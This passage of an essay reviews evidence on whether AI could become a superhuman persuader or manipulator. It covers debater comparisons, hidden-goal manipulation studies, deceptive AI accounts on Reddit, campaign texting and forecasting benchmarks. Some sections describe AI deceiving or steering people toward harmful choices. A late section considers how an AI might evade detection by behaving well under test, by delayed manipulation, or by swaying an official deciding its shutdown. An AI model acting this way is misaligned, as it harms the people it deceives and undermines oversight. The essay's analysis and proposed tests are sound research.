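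To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

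The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with the neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | 12.9 |

The AI beat the humans on all ten policies, and its lead was larger among people who had disagreed with the policy at the start. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's, and the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. These individual estimates are rough because most persuaders held only ten or twenty conversations, but persuaders in the same group seemed to differ very little.

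In three studies, the AI was more persuasive than the best humans. This refutes the view that humans are already at the ceiling of persuasion, at least for the narrow task of changing what strangers say about a policy at the end of a short text conversation. If humans were at the ceiling, the AI could at most have matched them. The effect is reproducible, as Popper required for a refutation, although the same team ran all three studies.

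### More words or better words?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote about 54 words at a time and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers tried improving the debaters and slowing down the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

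The researchers then limited an AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The AI therefore seems to have won by saying more, not by choosing its words better. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. But the restrictions changed the speed, length and content of the messages at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

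Someone who thinks humans are near the limit of persuasion could now say that the limit applies to messages of human length written at human speed. This would be a fair refinement by Popper's standards if they also predicted that no future AI would beat trained experts under the same restrictions. If an AI did beat them, we would learn more than from another win by an unrestricted AI, because it would show that the AI had found better things to say.

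The tie has mixed implications for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that speed gives machines little advantage in persuasion. The AI's whole lead in this experiment seems to have come from speed and volume. But without them, the AI did no better than well-prepared humans, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The software may also have exaggerated the importance of speed. Nobody could copy and paste, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaigner could send prepared answers. In a spoken conversation, nobody can usefully talk faster than the listener can follow, so much of the AI's advantage might disappear.

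### Earlier signs of a ceiling

Two years earlier, the evidence had seemed to point the other way. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on American political issues, and tested the messages in a survey of 25,982 people. An average-sized model moved opinions by 5.8 points. Some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) did about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most advanced models. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those human researchers wrote for comparison.

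Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they were more likely to write coherently and stay on the subject. The best models already did this every time, so Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the persuasiveness of single messages would soon reach a ceiling. In its account of the published version, Bocconi University reports that a model ten times larger might gain less than one point.

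But this was a limit on short messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message from the same model. They tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British participants, and measured how much different changes helped:

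- Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.
- Changing how the developer refined a model after its main training could matter more. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another of about the same size.
- Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.
- Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points.

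The researchers estimated that the best combination of all these would move opinions by 15.9 points. If the trend for computing power continued, doubling that figure through computing power alone would take ten billion times as much. This counts against the expectation that bigger models will become irresistible. But a superintelligence would probably differ from today's models in more than size, and the effect of the developer's later training shows that a model can improve without getting bigger.

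The small benefit from personal information is more relevant to the manipulation claim, because Yudkowsky's argument for that claim relies on an intelligence understanding its target well enough to find a weakness. If knowing about people were already a powerful tool, the personalised models should have done much better than the others, but they gained less than a point with every method tested.

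This is limited evidence against the claim. The models received only a person's initial rating, their explanation of it, and in some versions nine facts such as their age and political party. A defender can say that a superintelligence would know far more about people and use that knowledge better. That reply is testable if the defender also predicts that personal information will help more as models improve.

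### A tie that did not last

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the 12 comparisons used single messages.

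The results varied much more than chance would explain, so although the average difference was about zero, some results favored models and others favored humans. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that models did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, but with only 12 comparisons, this could easily be due to which studies they included.

If an experiment finds AI and humans equally persuasive, persuasion may have a ceiling at the human level, or AI may be passing that level as it improves. Testing newer models a year later would give better evidence of which is true than the first result does.

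Likelihood ratios can combine the two measurements. Using invented numbers, suppose that people who believed in a human ceiling gave an 80% chance of a tie in studies up to early 2025, and people who expected AI to keep improving gave 40%. The tie favours the ceiling by 2 to 1. Suppose also that the first group gave a 5% chance that an AI would beat champion debaters by mid-2026, and the second gave 60%. That result favours continued improvement by 12 to 1, so together the findings favour it by 6 to 1.

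Some people did make predictions in advance. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, as Tadepalli (2026) recalls in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* The paper *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave reasons to expect this: an AI can produce many replies and choose the best, it never gets tired, and it has no reputation to lose.

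Choosing the best of many replies made models only modestly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This increased persuasiveness by 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 points for commercial ones.

The same researchers made a better prediction when they wrote that AI could exceed even elite human persuaders because it can produce a lot of information almost instantly. Their 2026 experiments supported both the prediction and the reason for it, so it is less likely that they were right by luck.

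### Why beating experts says little about "anyone, anything"

None of these predictions required the manipulation claim to be true. People who expected AI to become a very good but resistible persuader could have made them too, so the win over the debaters gives almost no reason to prefer either view.

The experiments also measured averages, while the manipulation claim is about every individual. An average shift of 12.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by about 52 and the rest did not move. To test whether an AI could persuade any given person, researchers would have to retest the people who didn't move, using a better AI or giving the same AI more time.

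The experiments also don't clearly show an AI bypassing people's judgment. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that wins by offering more facts seems to be persuading, provided the facts are true and people have time to consider them. But 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, is too fast for anyone to check.

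In the 2025 study, about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model and method were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deceit more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, and the people it misled came away trusting AI more than those it had argued out of the theory.

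The AI was not much better at arguing for the truth than for falsehoods, which counts against the view that AI can persuade people only by informing them. But a later correction reversed the effect, which counts against the expectation that a deceived person will stay deceived. To keep lasting control over someone, an AI may also have to keep them away from other sources of information.

### Asking people for money

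People give up nothing by changing their opinion about the Parthenon Marbles, so even a huge effect on such opinions would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest.

In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 human canvassers could persuade people to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. After a text conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. In the first version of the paper, the AI raised 17.2 pence more per person than a neutral chat did and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more, so the AI's effect was nearly three times as large. In the revised version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, making the AI's effect more than three times as large.

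Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real-world donations. The canvassing firm raised its £824,297 from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 each from their own money, whereas participants in the experiment were given the money they could donate.

The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from what people say to something they do, which is evidence against the view that AI can change only stated opinions. But giving 20 pence to a well-known children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests, and many people are glad to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor could have predicted the same result from their existing views, so the likelihood ratio for their prediction is again close to 1.

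### Choices that harm the chooser

A few experiments have tried to get people to make bad choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial and emotional problems. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product they didn't need or blaming themselves for a conflict. Participants discussed the options with either a neutral AI or one secretly trying to steer them toward a harmful choice.

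In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases after using the manipulative AIs. The paper gives two figures for the neutral AI, 28% and 36%. In the emotional problems, the figures were about 42% for the manipulative AIs and about 13% for the neutral one. Most people thought the manipulative AIs had been helpful. Nobody asked them about hidden motives, but in the financial problems 13% of the people who used one manipulative version and 29% of those who used the other mentioned signs of a hidden motive. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% did for either version.

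The effects are large, but participants lost nothing by choosing badly, and people may be more careful with their own savings than with imaginary ones. The study also had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a good salesman would have done as well.

There are two ways to get someone to act against their interests: deceive them about what their interests are, as these AIs did, or get them to do something they know will hurt them. Confidence tricksters often succeed at the first, so it should not be surprising if AI does too. Caplan's ten words would have to achieve the second. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording covers both, so anyone who tests their prediction should say which one is being tested.

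In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. Participants then decided what to do with a small bonus of real money that they could otherwise keep.

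The investment task, where people thought they might double their bonus, was the only one in which the AI was significantly better than the cards at getting them to commit money. It had no clear advantage when people had to give the bonus up, either to support a cause or to try a supplement. This is weak evidence that people resist more when they see an action as a sacrifice. But the tasks differed in other ways, and participants found the AI less helpful and more repetitive when it discussed health.

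The donation study's AI did get people to give money away, but this need not contradict the Gemini result, because a cost can reduce an AI's effect without removing it. The comparisons also differed. The donation study measured its AI against a chat that contained no request, while Gemini was measured against cards that were also written to persuade.

When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30% of its replies contained one, compared with 9% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The extra tactics usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Sabour and colleagues also found that giving a model a list of established psychological strategies did not lead to more harmful choices than giving it a hidden goal alone.

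If minds had many weaknesses that a known trick could exploit, these lists should have helped more. The finding is therefore evidence against the comparison between persuading people and hacking computers, but only slight evidence, because humans had already discovered these tricks and the manipulation claim is about methods that only a superintelligence would find.

### Experiments that would tell us more

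A better test would measure how quickly people stop complying as the cost rises. Researchers could give each participant between £1 and £500 to keep if they refused a harmless request, such as typing a particular word, until a fixed deadline. Some participants would face an AI and others a professional salesperson, and all would know that the persuader wanted them to lose the money.

The main result would be the sum at which half of the participants gave in. Someone who thinks self-interest is a strong defence should predict a small sum, about the same for AI as for the salespeople, and no higher for later models. Someone who believes the manipulation claim should predict that the sum will keep rising. If it started at £3 and tripled with each generation of models, it would pass £500 after five generations. If it stayed at £3 while the models improved at everything else, that would be good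 evidence for resistance.

In a test of whether an AI can persuade people to type a particular word, participants would need a real reason to refuse. A participant who typed the word out of boredom would look like a success for the AI, so the researchers should include a group that faces no persuader and count how many of them type it anyway.

Longer contact could change the results in either direction. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants the same questions again, typically five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and when the researchers offered a new £1 bonus, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. In the 2025 study, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

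Repeated conversations might make up for this. Suppose that each one adds 12.9 points, that 40% of any effect survives each month, and that the effects simply add up. With one conversation a month, the total would level off at:

12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

With one conversation a week, about 81% of the effect would remain from each conversation to the next, and the same calculation gives about 68 points. Real effects could not keep adding up like this, because an AI would run out of new arguments and some people would reach the end of the scale. But the two figures differ so much that a 14-minute experiment cannot show what a year of regular contact would do. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one, five or twenty conversations could show this.

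Forewarning is easier to study. People in the opinion experiments did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and nobody told those in the harmful-choice study that their adviser was working against them. Previous research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but such a label does not warn people that the AI is trying to make them lose money.

Researchers could tell half of the participants about the AI's hidden goal. If the AI's influence on them then disappeared, a warning would be an easy and effective safeguard against today's systems. If most of the influence remained, the result would be worrying, and people who trust human judgment would not have predicted it.

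### What ethics rules leave untested

The strongest tests would put people's savings, health or safety at risk, so researchers are not allowed to run them. Akbulut and colleagues say causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. They invented the investment funds, supplements and campaign groups in their study and told participants so afterwards. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress.

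These precautions are right, but they probably make AI look less dangerous than it is. Real manipulators look for vulnerable people, and they don't explain the trick afterwards. Linch reports that people who run persuasion experiments find it hard to bring out an AI's full ability, for practical as well as ethical reasons. But the experiments also make persuasion easier in some ways, because participants are paid to keep talking to a stranger they would otherwise ignore.

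Safety concerns also limit what outsiders can check. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded their work, does not allow them to share the rest, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive AI. This is less of a problem than the secrecy around Yudkowsky's games, because the researchers registered their plans in advance and released the data behind their results. Still, an outsider who suspects that the AI used some unusual method can't look for it in the unpublished conversations.

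An ethics committee would forbid an experiment in which an AI tries to talk someone into ruining their life, whether or not the AI could succeed. The lack of a positive result is therefore equally likely under both views, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either. Each side can still misuse it, the sceptic by pointing out that no experiment has shown an AI doing this, and the believer by saying that experiments would show it if researchers were free to run them.

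## Why persuasion measured in experiments is hard to find outside them

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that AI's success at persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. If AI can out-persuade champion debaters, we might expect to see the effects outside experiments, because anyone can now use AIs that beat experts in studies, and campaigns and governments have much to gain from changing people's minds. Yet Tadepalli found no sign of effective AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections or in covert propaganda online.

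The argument covers AIs that communicate information and opinions directly. It leaves out other routes to influence, such as controlling what a social media platform recommends.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that by early September they had promoted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, and Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns admitted the ads were not very effective.

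This evidence is about AI-made advertising, whereas the AI in the experiments persuaded people in conversation. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. Such videos can mislead voters but can't answer their objections. The $187 million is also what campaigns paid to promote the ads, so it is a better measure of how many people saw them than of how much the AI contributed. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads.

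Text messages come closer to the experiments, since some campaigns used chatbots that could discuss the election with thousands of voters a day. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one in West Virginia, whose candidate personally opposed AI but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

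A reply rate of 1.7% seems ordinary for political texts. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won easily, but nobody reported a comparison group, so her victory is weak evidence for AI persuasion, just as the Republicans' defeat is weak evidence against it. The texting company Subtext advertises a peak reply rate of 4.77% for its AI product, which it calls nearly five times the industry standard, implying a standard of about 1%.

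Firms' figures can be hard to reconcile. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the firm Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people respond, but also that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Both figures could be true if the firm texted many people several times, or if many replies were requests to stop.

The low reply rate is also weak evidence about the AI's ability. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and that the AI takes over only when someone answers. The voters who didn't reply had therefore usually ignored a message written by a human.

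When few people reply to a campaign's texts, its total gain will look tiny however persuasive its AI is. Suppose the campaign texts 100,000 people and 1.7% reply. If the AI won over all 1,700 of them, it could change at most 1.7% of the votes. If it won over one in ten, it would gain 170 votes, far too few to notice in the result.

Tadepalli's remaining evidence from the midterms is the direction of the polling error. If AI ads had persuaded people, the polls should have partly missed a late swing towards the Republicans. Instead, Morris found in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) that Democrats beat their final polling averages by a mean of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of about 2.8 points in either direction since 1998.

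Morris attributes most of the error to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. In his own polls from September and October, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected national margin of about 14. Their voting history also matched the actual electorate's. Among those who had voted for Trump in 2024, 9% planned to vote for a Democrat, while 7% of the Trump voters who turned out did so. The difference is in the direction Republican ads would have pushed people, but it is within the margin of error.

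If turnout explains the miss, we can learn little about persuasion from its direction. An ad that changed someone's mind in August would already have affected the October polls. If late ads had moved the result one point towards the Republicans, the error without them might have been 4.5 points instead of 3.5, and nobody could detect that one-point effect from the polls. The midterms are good evidence against an AI that swings national elections by ten points through advertising, but they can't rule out an effect of one point.

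### Covert influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on propaganda campaigns that use ChatGPT. None of the five campaigns in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many campaigns used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The scale measures reach, however, not persuasion. Suppose a propagandist used a chatbot to forge a document, and the forged story spread until an official denied it. The denial would show that the story had reached people, but it wouldn't show that the story had changed anyone's mind.

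OpenAI's reports are a selected sample too, because they cover only operations that used its models and that it caught. A propagandist who ran an openly available model on private computers would not appear in them, and clumsy operations may be easier to catch than skilful ones. Researchers elsewhere have found some of the operations missing from these reports. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that posted more than 130,000 times to influence the 2024 US election. It says that researchers have identified and thoroughly studied relatively few such campaigns. A network's posts are easy to count, but measuring their effect would require knowing what readers would otherwise have believed.

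### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The most striking evidence that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory comes from a University of Zurich experiment that most people think should not have happened. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

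According to Linch, the AI accounts did better than 98% of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the same forum. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply but left out the most useful control, a human expert answering under the same conditions. They instead compared the AI with the forum's ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and may have had less time for each one. They also had no group of honest AI replies, so the results can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from its invented life stories. A delta records what someone said soon after reading a reply,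 and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

When the experiment became public in April 2025, the forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented to it, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics commission issued a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks its ethical violations make it more realistic, because real manipulators will also lie and won't ask for consent.

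r/ChangeMyView is unusual because people go there to read arguments against their own views, so the AI did not have to win their attention. If AI persuades people who are willing to listen and fails with everyone else, it should do well there and badly in unsolicited texts, which is roughly what happened.

### Court cases about long conversations

Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that months of conversation with a chatbot contributed to self-harm or suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, a mother made this allegation about the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants later agreed to settle. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy made a similar allegation about ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the boy had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly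 directed him to seek help.

These cases involve the people and lengths of contact that experiments have to exclude. Conversation logs can show how often someone used a chatbot, whether it encouraged or discouraged them, and whether it sent them to other people for help, but not what would have happened without it. People may talk to a chatbot more because they are already in distress, and other parts of their lives are usually changing at the same time. A settlement doesn't resolve the question of cause, and a verdict only decides whether the evidence in one case meets a legal standard.

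If 500 million people used a chatbot and died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 450 more deaths, which nobody could detect from the total. It might also prevent some deaths. A company could learn more by introducing each new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing how many people in each half needed emergency help.

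If the allegations in these cases are true, a chatbot can contribute to extreme harm without unusual skill, by agreeing too readily with a vulnerable person for too long. That would be a good reason not to treat the effect of a 14-minute conversation with a healthy volunteer as the upper limit of AI's influence. But it would not show that a chatbot can choose a goal and get a person to carry it out, as the manipulation claim requires, and it would provide little evidence about people who are not vulnerable.

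### Four explanations for the gap

The gap between experiments and field evidence could have several causes, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People don't give AI their attention | Among people who choose to talk to it, AI is about as persuasive as in experiments | People who listen to it outside a laboratory hardly change |
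| Rival persuaders cancel out | AI has a large effect when only one side uses it, and a smaller one once the other side responds | Effects are just as small in one-sided contests |
| Few have tried hard | Effects grow as campaigns put more money and skill into AI conversations | A large, well-funded attempt does no better than a small one |
| The experiments mislead | People say they have changed their minds but vote and spend as before | Randomly assigned contact with AI changes what people do months later |

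Tadepalli favours attention as the explanation. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the AI writes, whereas a canvasser first has to get someone to keep the door open. Many participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly.

Simon reached a similar view in September 2026. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still, so he expects both to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a million dollars would persuade between about 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000, which would help a campaign but fall far short of giving it control over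 the electorate.

People may also pay less attention once they know that an AI is contacting them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes "AI penalties" in a survey experiment in the United States and Britain. Participants imagined that a human or a chatbot had contacted them on behalf of a campaign they disagreed with. Imagined contact is a weak substitute for real contact, but campaigns can't always hide their use of AI. NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose it in the first message.

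Cancellation is a poor explanation for the AI ads because nearly all of them came from one side, although Democrats' ordinary ads and volunteers could still have offset them. It may become a better explanation for chatbots if both parties start using them. That would be little reassurance, because two persuaders can have no net effect on an election even though each has a large effect on the people it talks to. If one stopped, the other's influence would become visible.

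There is good evidence that few campaigns have tried hard. The texting company Convos helped ten campaigns in its first year and had reached about half of its target of 100 by July 2026. Its chatbot in Wisconsin drew only on material from the group that hired the company. Nobody seems to have trained a powerful model specifically to win votes and then given it a large budget. But this explanation becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters treat every failure as proof that the campaign should have tried harder. To avoid that, they could say how much spending and how capable a model would be enough, and accept the result if a 2028 campaign meets those conditions and still fails.

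Some evidence also supports the view that experiments mislead, since the effect on opinions in the 2026 study had mostly disappeared after several months. However, an experiment published in *Nature* counts against the idea that AI changes people's views only on trivial issues they don't care about. Participants talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate in a real American, Canadian or Polish election. Both Tadepalli and Simon report that these conversations changed participants' preferences more than traditional political ads do, though the participants had still agreed to listen.

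Campaigns could test the attention explanation fairly easily. Suppose 1.7% of people reply to a text, and talking to the AI makes each of them ten percentage points more likely to support a candidate. The average effect on everyone texted would be only 0.17 points. An experiment that randomly chose whom to text would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the campaign instead waited for replies and then randomly assigned those people to the AI or a neutral conversation, it would need only about 400 in each group.

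Vector Political had tens of thousands of conversations, so it could have run such a trial even if only one person in ten answered a follow-up survey. An effect close to the one found in experiments with recruited participants would suggest that attention is the main obstacle. If people who had chosen to reply hardly changed, the experiments would be misleading in some other way. Researchers already run field experiments on political influence. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports one from the 2024 US elections. Hölbling and colleagues called for more real-world studies that follow people over time.

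Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and in October 2026 estimated, with moderate uncertainty, that AI's persuasive ability lies between that of a typical human and that of a typical professional. Much of the apparent conflict with the finding that AI beats champion debaters is about what counts as persuasion. Linch defines it broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe, so an AI that makes good arguments but that nobody listens to would count as a poor persuader.

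The broad definition is more relevant to an AI takeover, since a superintelligence would have to get people to listen as well as persuade them. But it is harder to measure, and the field evidence doesn't test all of it. If humans write the opening texts, for example, we don't know how many replies an AI's own texts would have gotten. Low reply rates to campaign texts are also a poor guide to the influence of an AI that people already consult every day, because it would have their attention before it tried to persuade them of anything.

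The lack of field effects from today's AI is therefore only slight evidence against the manipulation claim. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who believes the claim gave a 90% chance that AI would have no visible effect on the 2026 midterms, and someone who rejects it gave 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, so seeing no effect should barely change anyone's confidence in the claim. It would be stronger evidence against a prediction that AI persuasion would transform elections by 2026.

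### Manipulation that leaves no trace

A defender of the manipulation claim can also reply that successful manipulation would go unnoticed, and that researchers would find only the propaganda that failed. People who know that someone has manipulated them often resist, so a skilled manipulator would make them think the idea was their own.

This is partly right. Most participants in the harmful-choice experiment thought the manipulative AIs had been helpful, so people's own reports are a poor way to detect manipulation. This also weakens one of Tadepalli's arguments, which relies on whether readers have ever seen effective AI persuasion online. Readers could easily have seen it without recognising it, or changed their minds without remembering why.

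An effect that nobody notices can still be measured. Suppose a company randomly gives 10,000 users a neutral assistant and 10,000 others an assistant that subtly favours a tax proposal. Afterwards, 50% of the first group support the proposal and 53% of the second. The users may all be unaware of any influence, and nobody could say which of them had changed their minds. Yet the difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Medical trials detect side effects in the same way, even when no patient can tell whether the drug caused their headache.

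An AI might avoid detection by behaving well whenever a conversation looked like a test. Researchers can make this harder by studying ordinary use. If a company randomly assigns its users to one of two models, and a model's conversations look the same as they would without the study, the model can't single out the people in the trial. To hide its influence, it would have to stop influencing users altogether. The comparison could miss this influence if both models push people in the same direction, so the researchers should also include people who use neither.

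Another check is to look at aggregate outcomes, since an AI that manipulates enough people to change something important will change a total such as votes, sales or donations. A single election is too noisy to reveal a small effect, but the effect may show up across many local elections. Suppose results in otherwise similar towns have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and an AI service becomes available in 200 randomly chosen towns a year before it reaches another 200. The difference between the two groups' average results that year would have a standard error of about half a point, so a two-point effect would be clear.

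The claim becomes untestable if its defender rejects each of these checks. They might say that users would not notice, that the AI would detect any trial, and that it would make every total look as it would have without manipulation. Every possible finding would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing nothing unusual would be no reason to suspect manipulation either. And an influence that changed no vote, purchase or decision would hardly be worth worrying about.

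Delayed manipulation is harder to rule out, because an AI could give good advice for years to earn people's trust and exploit that trust only once, at a decisive moment. Researchers who tested the AI before then would find no manipulation. The idea is still partly testable, because it implies that people will come to rely on the AI's advice more and check it less. Researchers could measure this by occasionally giving volunteers a harmless piece of bad advice and seeing how many follow it. If people remained just as careful after years of good advice, the plan would be less likely to work.

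Persuasion is hardest to detect when an AI needs to influence only one person, such as a minister deciding whether to shut it down. Researchers would have no comparison group, and one changed decision would not noticeably affect any overall count. The best available evidence would be a complete record of what the AI told the minister, which other people could compare with independent advice on the same question. This could reveal lies or missing facts that were important. But if the AI had only chosen which true things to mention first, the record might show nothing wrong, and nobody could be sure whether a different order would have changed the minister's decision.

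## What forecasting benchmarks can and cannot show

Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, whereas influence over one minister may be impossible to measure. Forecasting contests are therefore the most direct evidence on the part of the unpredictability claim that concerns forecasting. In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in two such contests.

### How ForecastBench works

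Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, from questions that nobody could answer yet, so that no AI could have seen the answers in its training data. The organisers now release 500 questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them, called "dataset questions", from regularly updated statistics. An example is whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines. The other half, called "market questions", come from websites where people bet on events or estimate their probability. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, one for each of several dates between a week and ten years ahead.

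The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions. Each first worked alone on 20 questions. From about halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Today's AIs answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how the benchmark adjusts for this. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error:

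adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

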